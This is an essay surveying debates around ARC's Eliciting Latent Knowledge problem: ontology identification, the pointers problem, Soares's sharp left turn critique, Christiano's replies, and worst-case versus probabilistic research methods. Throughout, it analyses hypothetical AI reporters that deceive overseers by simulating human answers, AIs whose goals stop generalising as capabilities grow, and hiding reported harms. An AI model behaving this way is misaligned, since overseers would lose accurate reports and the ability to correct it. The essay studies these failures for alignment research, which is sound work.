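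V(a) = p·c + Σ P(w)·D(w, a)

where the sum runs over the classical universes w, P(w) is the probability of each, and D(w, a) is the amount of diamond that the action produces there. The first term is the same for every action. If p were 0.999999, the agent would still choose entirely on the basis of the other one in a million. A sensible agent would decide that carbon had "really" been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and knows of no candidate formula for it.

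A commenter on the page calls the whole problem an artefact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's model of the world, an approach everyone already agrees won't work for real values. If the agent had instead learned from experience what a word refers to, the same learning could carry the word over to the new physics, updating the agent's idea of what it was looking for along with its beliefs. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

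In ELK, ARC never writes down a definition of diamond. The reporter learns from labelled examples, and it can still learn to answer as a human would instead of reporting what the model knows. So at least part of the old difficulty of defining what we want remains when a system learns from examples instead.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* approaches the same difficulty from the human side. It models a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions with the highest expected utility. The person's values depend on latent variables, which they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy, and it isn't enough for them to think so. An AI that asked people to rank pictures of possible worlds might learn only that they dislike seeing mass graves in the news, and then prefer worlds in which the killing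 goes unreported.

The latent variables that a person's values depend on belong to that person's model of the world and may have no counterpart anywhere else. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the person's values may have nothing to apply to. Solving the pointers problem means finding which functions of which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the person's latent variables, and defining "correspond".

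Wentworth considers the pointers problem the primary conceptual barrier to alignment, and he thinks the hard part is the "pointers" rather than the "values". Christiano and colleagues consider his problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification. If they are both right, the doubters are right that ELK contains the central difficulty. But ELK would also have isolated something, since it keeps the pointers and sets most of the values aside. Wentworth also gives a reason to think that some pointers exist. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern that people call trees, because looking at one tree tells you about other trees.

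ARC asks for less than earlier work on ontology identification, which often sought a translation robust enough to evaluate complex actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC wants right answers in cases as plain as sensor tampering. The related problem of model splintering is how to carry a reward function over to a new model, starting from a partial translation that is good enough for the plain cases. Christiano and colleagues describe this as in some sense the "other half" of ontology identification and explicitly set it aside.

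### Truth compared with diamond

In a 2022 survey of alignment proposals, Soares considers the proposal to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting to deceive anyone. He compares this with building a diamond maximiser, a highly capable system that keeps maximising diamond, which he says nobody knows how to do. Building one would be an enormous advance, he argues, because it would require the ability to keep such a system directed at one chosen thing. Getting the system to answer operators' questions truthfully would be a similar advance, and he expects it to be harder. Diamond is just carbon in a tetrahedral lattice, whereas a definition of truth has to account for how the AI communicates and what is going on in the operators' minds. It also has to settle which translations of a foreign concept would be manipulative and what an honest answer may leave out.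 He suspects that people overlook this because truth is so abstract that they forget it is also a physical phenomenon, far removed from the AI's raw inputs.

Soares made this comparison about truthful AI, but he connects it to ELK with a dilemma. As the AI becomes far more capable, its concepts may stop making sense to the reporter, which then fails. If the reporter can still understand them, it can decode an alien mind, which probably takes a lot of capability. The developers then have a second very capable system to keep accurate, which was the problem with truthful AI. Soares warns that his survey argues with imagined versions of people's plans and may misrepresent them. His version of ELK includes a third system, which the SmartVault doesn't have, that uses the reporter's answers to train bad behaviour out of the AI.

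Christiano and colleagues describe a more concrete way the problem could reappear inside its own solution. To make a forecast, a predictor might train a small model of its own, for example to quickly simulate how the objects in a room interact. The small model could have latent knowledge too. To report that knowledge, the reporter would have to learn an inner reporter, which could also be either a translator or a simulator. The developers are looking for a translator, but the reporter only has to get a low training loss, so it might learn an inner reporter that answers as a human would. ARC calls this the meta-human-simulator.

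ARC has some preliminary ideas for dealing with this. People could use imitative generalization to identify the inner learner and then apply ELK to it. Or a solution to ELK might carry over unchanged from the outer level to the inner one. ARC thinks it is plausible that the inner problem becomes straightforward once someone has solved the outer one, but also plausible that the inner problem contains most of the difficulty.

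Whether Soares's dilemma works depends on whether a capable reporter would have aims that need aligning. A dictionary can be enormous without having any aims, and the vault's direct translator looks like a dictionary. However, Christiano and colleagues say that the worst cases for ELK are those where the translation is more complex than the original predictor. Gradient descent would have to produce a translator of that size, and nobody could confirm by reading it that it was only a dictionary. The dilemma is therefore a good reason not to assume that the reporter will be the easy part of the system, though it doesn't prove that the original problem returns in full.

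### Postponed questions that return

ARC expected some of the issues it excluded to come up again, and several do so fairly early. The formal goal is that the trained model never gives an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′. This goal depends largely on the meaning of "knows", which ARC leaves to human judgement, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of the problem until somebody has solved it. They include more technical signs of knowledge in their conditions for a counterexample. Suppose the reporter answers that the diamond is on the pedestal (A) when it is in the thief's bag (A′). One sign that the model knew better is that some feature of its computation is robustly correlated with the diamond's location, and that this correlation helps cause the model's low loss. Another is that, on this occasion, the model's predictions score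 much better because of that feature in the real world than they would in some counterfactual world where A was the better answer.

ARC treats such signs as neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge, since it can imagine a model that shows all of them and still doesn't intuitively know. The comparison with a counterfactual world also brings back an issue from the list of exclusions, because someone has to say what would have happened if the diamond had stayed on its pedestal. That is easy in the SmartVault, and the breaker needs only easy cases, but it would be much harder for anyone who wanted an automatic test of what a model knows.

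Questions about human values also return. Delegation to future selves relies on people's judgements about whom they trust, and ARC has to stop an AI from scoring well by making those people easy to please. Christiano and colleagues want someone from outside a possible future to evaluate it, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating its inhabitants. But that person's preferences may differ from those of everyone who would live there, which ARC lists as a serious complication.

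Values may enter even earlier, in the translation itself. Arbital observes that when people redefine a category in terms of its parts, they also decide its borderline cases. If "person" came to mean a certain arrangement of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition would imply an answer to whether chimpanzees are people. Similarly, when the diamond maximiser discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* contains a related puzzle. ARC's labels are answers to objective questions. If a small set of them is enough to find the right translation, and that translation requires an understanding of human values, where did the information about values come from? One reply is that it came from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find. That seems logically right to me, but it doesn't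 explain what would make training find that boundary rather than another one that fits the same labels.

The most striking return is in the approach ARC was most excited about in 2021, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the translator exposes some internal structure in the predictor that links the two moments. The human simulator instead meets the expectation by searching for a story that a human would find consistent. If a training procedure could distinguish these reasons, it could favour the translator.

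One proposal is to treat this as a test of a hypothesis H: the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality, and the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. Call the reason that the procedure finds R. By Bayes' rule, H becomes more likely than not roughly when

P(R | H) / P(R | a random reporter) > 1 / P(H)

If the prior probability were one in a million (an invented figure), R would have to be more than a million times more likely under H than for a random reporter.

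To use this test, someone has to say what a reason is. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it might be a quick way to verify a property, a set of local relationships that add up to a larger one, or a fact about which variables are independent of each other. They concede that the idea is vague and will probably run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers have worked on for many years. Their favourite solution therefore raises again the question they had postponed, of what it means to understand a model. They think the question now has a clear purpose, because an account of reasons has to distinguish two particular reporters.

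Researchers could try to avoid the reporter by reading the predictor's knowledge directly from its internals. This might work well if a single neuron represented the diamond. But in the hard cases, they would have many possible interpretations of the network and would need a way to choose the correct one. Christiano and colleagues think that anyone who could fully define the checks for choosing it would already have a plausible solution to ELK.

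### How far ARC's replies go

ARC can answer much of Soares's comparison by pointing out that its questions are simple. The owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, which is a question about the outside world, and doesn't ask whether the AI is lying or what it is trying to do. Most of what makes truth a trickier concept than diamond, such as what an answer may honestly leave out, matters much less when only unambiguous failures count.

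Plain questions also help with concepts that are partly mistaken, like Wentworth's ghosts. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and people who blame flu on miasma ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to answer yes if a virus was responsible, because the virus produces the pattern that these people explain by miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, the reporter should answer no. The boundaries are fuzzy, but the example suggests that a partly mistaken concept can still refer to something real.

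This reply removes the difficulty that truth adds, but the reporter still has to find the diamond in a model that represents it in some unknown way.

Another reply is that the reporter doesn't need a goal. It only has to compute a function of the predictor's state, whereas a diamond maximiser has to keep pursuing diamond as it grows more capable and reshapes the universe. Someone could solve ELK and still not know how to make an agent pursue diamond, so in this respect ELK is a smaller problem than the one Soares compares it with.

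I think this is the best of the replies, but the vault example weakens it, because a search procedure there chooses plans partly by the reporter's answers. Suppose the reporter wrongly answers "safe" for one plan in a million, and the search considers a billion plans. About a thousand dangerous plans will pass, and if any of them also rates better than the safe plans, the search will choose it. So even though the reporter isn't optimising anything, its answers have to stay accurate when something else optimises against them, which is much of what made it hard to specify a goal.

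ARC's last reply is about research method. ARC has no general account of what the direct translator should do, but it can invent worlds in which the right answer is clear. Christiano and colleagues work through one such world based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor knows the rules and keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. They think in terms of objects, each of which is in fact a precise pattern of cells. A "D", for example, has five cells and moves diagonally.

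To find the probability that a D will be at some place and time, the direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D and adds up the probability of every history in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator computes the cell counts that people would see, then infers which objects they would believe in. Both reporters are specific enough for ARC to write as short programs, so the builder and breaker don't need to agree on a theory of reference before asking which one a training strategy would produce.

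ARC could write the target down because it invented both ontologies and the table that connects them. Even here, the table includes a choice. The humans also recognise an "A", which has four cells and stays still. The familiar pattern that fits this description is a two-by-two square, but four cells arranged around an empty centre fit it too. If the table lists only the square, the other pattern isn't an A, although it does everything the humans expect of one. ARC would set this aside as a borderline case, which its rules allow. A strategy that could recover the rest of the table from labels alone would also be real progress on the older problem, and it would be easy to check because ARC already knows the answer in this world.

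## The case that the hardest part is left out

Soares argues that ELK leaves out the part of alignment most likely to make a plan fail. He thinks most other alignment research leaves it out too. His complaint is nearly the opposite of the doubters', who say that ARC kept the whole difficulty of alignment and gave it a new name.

Nate Soares argues that the missing part is the sharp left turn, in which an AI's capabilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and for a long time human drives served that end fairly well. Then people became much more capable and invented birth control, which let them satisfy those drives without having children. Similarly, developers might train a system to make diamond-like things in many environments, but it might do something else once it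 becomes much more capable.

Soares considers a solution to this problem necessary but not sufficient for alignment, and he endorses work on other real problems. He objects that ELK doesn't engage with this one.

### How the reporter could fall behind

In the plan that Soares criticises, the reporter reveals when a developing AI starts to contemplate deception, so that gradient descent can correct it. If the AI then takes the sharp left turn, misalignments that previously made no difference start to matter, and the developers have to remove them from a system that is already dangerous.

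Gradient descent may be the wrong tool for correcting an AI that has gained new abilities, because those abilities might not have come from gradient descent. Humans accumulated technological knowledge in their culture rather than in their genes, so someone who could edit only genes would have struggled to correct what people learned from textbooks. If an AI's new abilities also come from something like culture, developers may not be able to fix its behaviour easily or quickly by adjusting its parameters.

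Soares also expects the AI to develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. He imagines researchers scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. The researchers decode most of the visual cortex. They find hunger but no concept of genetic fitness, so they plan to correct the animals' motives once the animals are clever enough to have the concept. Their tools work well up to the primates. Then one species invents a language and abstract mathematics, and tools that could read what an animal was picturing are little help with its thoughts about topology. A reporter could likewise suddenly become much worse at interpreting the AI, just as the AI's capabilities start to generalise. A reporter capable enough to keep up would raise the dilemma about truthful AI again, since developers would have to keep it accurate through a sharp left turn of its own.

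A reply from ARC's side said that Soares had misdescribed ELK. ARC doesn't think developers can rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know. ELK is for getting answers to narrow questions about what an action will lead to, which is one ingredient in outer alignment. The sharp left turn seems to fall roughly under inner alignment, and ARC did not intend ELK to solve it. The reply accepts that ELK omits what Soares cares about but denies that this is a fault. Christiano concedes less in his own, much longer reply.

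### Christiano's reply

Christiano's answer to the worry about concepts is that the reporter changes along with the model. ARC usually thinks about a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. If θₜ is the model after t steps and rₜ is its reporter, ARC is looking for an update procedure U, with

rₜ₊₁ = U(rₜ, θₜ, θₜ₊₁)

such that rₜ₊₁ is honest whenever rₜ is. With an honest reporter at the start and a U that never fails, the reporter at the end would be honest too, however strange the model's concepts had become. It is as if the researchers scanned the animals after every mutation and adjusted their tools each time.

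The procedure would have to be extremely reliable. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure (an invented figure), a run of a million steps would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure. Nobody has such a procedure, since finding one would be most of solving ELK. Christiano therefore takes the worry about concepts to be either that ELK might not be solvable or a repeat of the point that capabilities can come from somewhere other than gradient descent.

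He wants to discuss more specifically what the AI is computing and why that computation stays correlated with reality outside the training distribution, and then ask whether the reporter stays correlated too. When he does this himself, he finds no large obstacle. ARC's researchers regularly do it for abilities that would generalise widely, such as a causal model that holds everywhere, longer chains of valid deduction, or continued trial and error after deployment. Soares does not name a computation on which the reporter fails.

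One could object that people can only test examples they understand, whereas the danger comes from AI reasoning they don't understand. Christiano anticipates this objection. People can take a fact about reasoning that humans happened to discover and ask whether a strategy would have worked if they hadn't. They can also suppose that the AI relies on some mathematical or causal fact unknown to humans. Many of ARC's strategies also never require a person to explain why the AI's thinking works. A penalty on computation, for example, would favour a fast reporter whether or not anyone understood it. This reply works well for gaps in human knowledge that people can describe from the outside, but less well for forms of thinking that nobody has imagined.

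On the origin of new abilities, Christiano agrees that gradient descent need not supply them all. He gives four examples of other sources:

- The AI searches internally for hypotheses that fit the data or policies that work.
- Patterns of thought compete inside the AI, and the ones that gain power come to dominate its behaviour, even if the AI never predicted that they would work well.
- The AI reasons about how to think better and chooses its next thoughts by their expected results.
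- The AI adopts new algorithms that bring alignment risks of their own.

He thinks some of these difficulties are real but that none fundamentally changes the problem. Aligning an internal search looks to him much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't access the search directly. Training has to reward the model for aligning its search, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively thinks ARC's approaches would meet the first requirement if they worked at all. The second is hard to discuss without a specific scheme.

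Competition between patterns of thought is trickier, because the optimiser has less control over it. In an extreme case, a large enough network could be catastrophically misaligned before any training, because some patterns of activation win out within a single pass through the network. One response is to run an explicit search powerful enough to find whatever the competition would have produced. Christiano calls this tough but not obviously impossible, and gives it low priority because it is far from existing systems.

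Christiano hopes that an aligned AI that improves its own thinking will try to think in an aligned way. In the same way, if people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that increased it. The AI could still try to stay aligned and fail, by adopting a technique with risks it didn't foresee. Christiano would treat that AI much as people treat future generations, who will also face alignment problems, and try to leave it in a good position to solve them.

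This hope depends on the model being aligned when the self-improvement begins. Soares describes misalignments that were there all along, and a model that only appeared aligned would have no reason to keep its later thinking honest. So Christiano's argument about self-improvement does not apply to Soares's case, although Soares gives little evidence that this case is the likely one.

The step-by-step argument also depends on little happening between steps. In one commenter's reading of Soares, gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and the trained model does its own learning, as a person does within a lifetime. The model might think, learn and plan for a billion subjective seconds between two adjustments of its parameters, so the whole sharp left turn could take place between rₜ and rₜ₊₁. Updating the reporter after every step would then not be enough, because the reporter would also have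 to follow the learning inside the model.

### Learners inside the model

ARC had already identified this problem. Christiano and colleagues very tentatively divide the difficulty of ELK into ontology identification and learned optimisation, which covers cases where the trained model itself runs a search or learning process. They call learned optimisation a plausible candidate for the "hardest part". They also doubt that anyone can separate the two precisely, and they distrust research that assumes one is solved to work on the other, because it may miss something important.

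ARC expects the direct translator to work even if a model makes long chains of logical deductions and uses clever rules to choose the next one, because the translator only has to interpret the model's internal statements. The problem arises when the model builds something with knowledge of its own, like the small inner model of objects in a room that could lead the reporter to learn a second human simulator.

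In another of ARC's cases, the predictor plans using a model of the world and a scratchspace, which could be actual pen and paper. To forecast what the camera will show, it uses the world model to work out which sequence of calculations in the scratchspace is likely to give the best-scoring forecast. The knowledge people want is in the world model, but the planning is directed at a low training loss.

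Christiano and colleagues have three preliminary ideas for this case. One is to use imitative generalization to learn the inner model directly, in a form people can use. The inner model ought to be simpler than the whole predictor, since the predictor contains it. If people with AI assistants could use it as well as the predictor does, training might find the inner model on its own, and developers could apply ELK to it in the usual way.

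Another idea is to require each answer to come with some evidence that it is good, called a certificate. For instance, the certificate might show that the answer came from the fastest function that does well on a broad range of training questions. To produce the certificate, the planner might have to solve ELK for its own inner model.

The remaining idea is to change nothing and hope that a planner optimising for a good score on the ELK objective will arrive at honest answers. ARC is somewhat sceptical, because a sufficiently powerful model can probably distinguish inputs that could have appeared in its training set from those that could not. If it uses reasoning to achieve a low loss, it may behave very differently on the second kind.

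The SmartVault's owner never had to ask what the AI was trying to do, but once the predictor plans, its aim affects whether its reports are honest. This is close to the failure Soares describes, and it occurs within ELK.

The planner may also use its scratchspace to run an algorithm that acquires further knowledge. Developers would then have two smaller ELK problems, one for the inner model and one for the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues think a realistic AI would probably contain a fuzzy mess of many such learners. They see no particular reason this would make the problem impossible, but expect it to be very hard to work on before anyone has solved the simpler case.

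ARC says that ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, because until they have a clear picture of it, they can't tell whether their ideas about learned optimisers will work or whether there are more hard cases after those. Solving ontology identification would leave as much difficulty as had been overcome if the right figure is 50%, and nineteen times as much if it is 5%. If ELK held 60% of the difficulty of alignment, a figure chosen only for illustration, then ontology identification, which takes up nearly all of ARC's analysis, would hold between 3% and 30% of the difficulty of alignment.

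ARC began with ontology identification because it is the base case. People can study it without thinking about inner learners, but they can't train an inner learner to use a solution to ELK without knowing what a solution looks like. This is a sensible reason to do the work in that order, but it doesn't show that most of the difficulty lies in the base case. Soares is right that abilities from outside gradient descent threaten the part of ELK that ARC had worked out in detail. Handling those abilities is still part of ELK as ARC defines it, because ARC wants the reporter to work however training shapes the model.

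### The argument over concreteness

More broadly, Christiano complains that the sharp left turn is too vague to guide research. He asks what the supposed leap in capabilities looks like, why it poses different problems from gradient descent, and why particular approaches would fail to generalise. John Wentworth, who had identified the pointers problem as the core of alignment, objected to holding the idea to that standard.

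In what he called an uncharitable summary, Wentworth said ARC was assuming that finding a faithful, concrete version of the problem is not the hard part, and that its method automatically fails whenever it is. Work on the clear parts might slowly clarify some of the rest, but he didn't expect that to be fast enough. He would rather study the failures of many different strategies, identify the recurring bottleneck, and search for a formulation that covers all the cases. Someone who studies one failure of one strategy may end up with a formulation too narrow to apply to anything else.

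He compared Christiano to someone who says nobody has any idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a phase 3 trial produces a statistically significant result. He also thought a method that only repairs known failures would systematically produce plans that ignore unknown ones. He called this the opposite of security mindset, the habit of looking for the unexamined assumptions on which a system's safety depends.

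Christiano replied that a difficulty can be concrete without being formalised. It is concrete in his sense if people can give examples where it defeats particular approaches, can say where it will appear when they break the problem into parts, and would change their minds if it turned out not to be there. Deceptive systems, mismatched ontologies and human judges whom a debater can exploit all meet this standard. He agreed that researchers should generalise from many failures, and said ARC does much the same thing every day. But he knew of no strategy that avoids all the more basic failures and is then defeated by a sharp left turn, so he did not believe that anyone had found the sharp left turn by looking for a pattern in failures.

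To show how the dispute felt from ARC's side, Christiano invented a cryptographer who notices that proposals for secure communication are open to man-in-the-middle attacks. In these attacks, someone relays messages between two people who each believe they are talking directly to the other. The cryptographer works on better ways to distribute keys, so that people can tell whose key they have. A sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that anyone with a true security mindset would worry about the unknown risks. Christiano admitted that this was not a fair summary of Wentworth's view. He argued that distributing keys does not solve security but is still the right kind of thing to work on, and that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks.

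Another participant wanted to add a third character, an engineer who builds quantum computers. The cryptographer could distribute every key correctly and still fail if a quantum computer could break the encryption. This is a fair warning about shared assumptions. But people can specify which machine would run which algorithm against which ciphers, and once somebody had done so, cryptographers could start working on the threat. Christiano is asking for a description of that kind.

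The cryptographer analogy is a good defence of ARC's method but a weaker one of its claim about ELK, because man-in-the-middle attacks can be worth studying even if they aren't the core of security.

Christiano and Wentworth would accept different things as evidence. Christiano would accept a description of a computation on which the reporter fails, or a more precise argument that the unknown workings of an AI are likely to be much worse for ELK than any that people can write down. He concedes that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail in a way nobody can illustrate, and says he is looking for such arguments. Wentworth would act earlier, on a pattern he recognises but cannot yet formalise, and would give it up if trying to formalise it showed that the pattern wasn't real. Soares wants to know why the property that developers train for should survive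 the sharp left turn when other properties don't.

Wentworth argued that his approach is better because it uses strictly more evidence. That would follow if people were good at weighing intuitions about abstract problems, but another participant thought that people get lost in abstractions very easily and should therefore look for concrete examples much more often. Wentworth is still right that if nobody can yet describe a difficulty, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, particularly when it concerns machines that nobody has built.

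### What a perfect reporter would leave undone

The problems that ELK omits are those that would remain if somebody solved it in the worst case. The worry that an AI will acquire concepts the reporter can't handle would not remain, because a worst-case solution has to work for whatever concepts the AI acquires. That worry is a reason to expect ELK to be hard, or perhaps impossible.

Soares's survey offers some support for this reading. He applauds Wentworth's work on natural abstractions (the idea that objective facts about the world determine which concepts are useful) as an attempt to solve the actual problem. As Soares describes it, the work aims to identify an AI's concepts in a way that stays stable when the AI's ontology changes, which he calls "step one" in the larger challenge of directing the AI's motivations at a chosen concept. A worst-case solution to ontology identification would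 complete at least part of that step, so ELK is closer to the problem he considers hard than his criticism suggests.

ELK leaves out the rest of the challenge. In the same survey, he says that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, would solve the hard problems only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI's architecture would have to let people aim it at a concept of their choosing, and people would have to understand the AI deeply enough to aim it. A perfect reporter would meet much of the first condition, but it would not change what the AI is aiming at.

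This hardly matters in the SmartVault, where an honest answer is enough to block a plan. It matters much more if the AI chooses and carries out plans by itself. Even if the reporter truthfully answered that the factory in Tanzania is making nanodrones, the overseers would still need a way to stop and correct the AI. ARC hopes that the techniques behind a solution to ELK would also help against deceptive systems, but honest answers alone would not be enough.

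A similar argument came up in an exchange about the complexity of human values. One participant held that even with a perfect black box for evaluating exactly what should go inside an AI, alignment would still be too hard, because nobody knows how to direct an AI toward any chosen goal. The other answered that this did not rebut the narrower claim that outer alignment is easier than people had said. Both points carry over to ELK. The lack of a way to give an AI chosen goals does not refute ARC's claim that ELK is a large part of outer alignment. But it counts against the suggestion that ELK may be hiding all the "real meat" of alignment, unless giving an AI the right goals turns out to be easy once people can see everything it knows.

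How much the omission matters also depends on how likely the sharp left turn is. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers whose views Soares had imagined, agreed that the plans he favours don't engage much with it, and defended this by saying he thinks the turn is unlikely. Richard Ngo, another of those researchers, gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20%.

Much of the case for expecting it comes from a comparison with evolution, which another commenter thought was the wrong one. Evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through their reward circuitry and the way they learn, and each person's values then grew out of their own experience. There are also billions of examples of people learning values, while the human species evolved only once. Somebody who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe out dogs if they became immensely powerful. A critic answered that people often do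 badly in an environment very different from the one that formed them, such as when they move from a high-trust community to one full of conflict. Human lives may well be the better comparison for how training produces values, but they are poor evidence about what follows a sudden, enormous gain in ability, since no person has ever had one.

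## The case that the worst-case standard creates the difficulty

Someone who expects ELK to be manageable doesn't have to refute any of ARC's counterexamples. They can grant that some possible predictor would defeat every known training strategy, and still doubt that developers will ever train that predictor. Let h(T, θ) be 1 if strategy T gives predictor θ an honest reporter, and 0 if it doesn't. ARC in effect judges a strategy by its worst result over all plausible predictors:

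min h(T, θ)

A developer might care more about the chance of success with whatever predictor training actually produces:

Σ P(θ)·h(T, θ)

A strategy that fails on only one predictor, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising, scores 0 by ARC's measure and 0.999 by the developer's. On this view, ELK looks as hard as alignment because ARC's measure makes almost any problem look hard.

That is a little unfair to ARC, which doesn't demand success on every conceivable predictor. In *My research methodology*, Christiano explains that when a failure story contradicts something he knows about the world, he may write down an assumption that makes alignment possible and then discard every story that violates it. The Cakey plan relies on one such assumption, strategy stealing. So ARC can shrink the set of plausible predictors, and much of the disagreement is about how far it should.

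### How the worst case might never arrive

Christiano and colleagues find two hopes among optimists, that honesty will generalise from easy questions and that weaker AIs will be enough. Both imply that the worst case may never matter. ARC considers the first hope plausible at first sight. The predictor has already inferred what is happening in order to make its forecast, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to report what it inferred. If that fails, people may find another method that works, such as reverse-engineering the network.

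The plan to use only weaker AIs, and to oversee them through methods such as debate, could succeed even if training a superintelligence on easy questions would produce a human simulator. But the weaker systems have to finish their work before somebody builds systems that people can't oversee.

ARC's main reason for worrying about the worst case also concerns timing. It fears that a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, particularly if the strategy relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people. There may be few clear warnings and little time to develop a replacement, and rapid progress would make both problems worse.

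Christiano and colleagues also think worst-case research would help both kinds of optimist even if it never finds a solution. People who rely on generalisation would learn which failures to measure and watch for, and would have other strategies to try if experiments go badly. People who rely on weaker AIs would have a better idea of how far they can trust debate, and some of the work they hope to delegate would already be done.

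### Whether minds share their concepts

Translation would be much easier if the predictor's concepts were mostly the same as ours. Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions gives a reason to expect this. A diamond holds together, so its current position is a good guide to where it will be in a minute. A predictor with limited computation does better by tracking the diamond as one thing than by tracking every atom in it. People face the same world and also have limited computation, so they and the predictor should both end up with something like a variable for the diamond. The direct translator could then look up the answer, and the lookup would stay short even as the predictor grew. That would undercut ARC's objection to penalising complicated reporters, which depends on translation becoming more complex as the predictor grows.

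Christiano and colleagues accept that large language models may think mostly in human concepts that researchers haven't found yet. They consider it equally possible that the models do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation, and that models will become harder to understand as they pass human ability.

Even completely shared concepts would leave a problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assume that the AI's model of the world contains exactly the same variables as the real environment, and that questions refer to them in a shared language. This is a stronger assumption than most believers in natural abstractions would make. They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if it is the AI's own best guess, given what it observes:

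P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ

where P is the AI's own probability. An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess. In one of their examples, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and gets every label right. An AI that reports what the engineer would say then earns the same reward as an honest one, until it meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

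Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this setting, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

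So the tie between the two reporters doesn't depend on an alien ontology. But the second theorem shows only that training *may* produce the simulator, not how likely this is. It also applies only to strategies with no preference among AIs that perform equally well, whereas real training procedures favour some solutions over others. An optimist can accept the theorem and reply that certainty was never available. Shared concepts might still help by making the honest reporter simpler, and so the one that training tends to find.

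### Why Christiano works on the worst case anyway

Most techniques for avoiding serious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how they change as they get larger. Christiano would like a technique that works however those facts turn out. He admits in *My research methodology* that finding one may be impossible, but thinks it could be easier in some ways than the practical problem.

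The worst-case standard speeds up research, because it usually takes less time to think of a single story about how an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in practice. Christiano and colleagues think they can test many strategies on paper in the time an experimenter takes to implement one. Simple and extreme toy cases also become legitimate tests, since the algorithm has to work there too. Researchers also don't have to forecast what AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive, because an algorithm that holds up against a very wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working on whatever AI is built.

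Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. His optimism comes partly from theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or clearly understand why they can't. If alignment fails in the worst case, he hopes to learn which simple situations make it fail. He also thinks there may be an even chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only empirical work will matter, so he wants people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time. His focus on the worst case is therefore a bet on a research method, which he can make without thinking the worst case is likely.

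The standard doesn't rule out experiments either. Christiano expects a theoretical solution to depend on quantities that researchers have to measure. For example, a theoretical argument might show that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more to train than an unaligned one, but it matters a great deal whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times.

A common complaint is that the failure stories involve networks nobody would ever train, such as one that simulates low-level physics or makes deductions from a list of axioms. Christiano replies that capable networks will take steps that resemble deduction or Bayesian updating, and that he has never seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. People are more likely to understand some neuron in a large, messy model, but less likely to understand every part. Christiano and colleagues add that it would be strange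 for a reporter to work on realistic predictors but fail on a tidy Bayes net.

This is a good reply to the complaint about messiness, but the argument from natural abstractions relies on the limited computation of real predictors. A predictor with a separate node for every point in space would take far too much computation to run. If the limits that rule it out also push predictors towards concepts like ours, then ARC's toy cases leave out what would make translation easy. Christiano dealt with a similar problem by replacing his atom-level simulator with a simpler but alien model, but the two sides disagree about whether limited predictors would be alien.

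### Playing the game with probabilities

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thinks people can keep the builder and the breaker without the worst-case standard. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he lets the builder argue for a probabilistic conclusion if the builder states the assumptions that make a failure unlikely. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the two then ask how probable each one is.

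His example is a builder whose plan needs at least one of several coin flips to come up heads. The breaker answers that they might all come up tails. With ten fair coins, that happens once in 1,024 times, which may be far too often for a plan that has to prevent a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore the possibility. Under the worst-case standard, the breaker's objection would defeat the plan in both cases.

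The probabilities are harder to estimate outside coin flipping. Demski warns that an improbable counterexample can point to many similar ones that together are too likely to dismiss. If a breaker could find 200 independent counterexamples with a 0.1% chance each (invented figures), the chance that at least one occurs would be about 18%. The builder's coins also have to be independent. Reporters trained in the same way may all fail in the same way, in which case a thousand would be no safer than one.

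Demski suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before an argument does. Imagine three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each of which uses a different pair. Any one assumption can turn out false and an argument will survive. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of being true (again an invented figure), a single argument would hold with probability 81%, and at least one of the three would hold with probability

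3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

He adds that such counts can easily become meaningless, because people can raise them by accepting weaker arguments.

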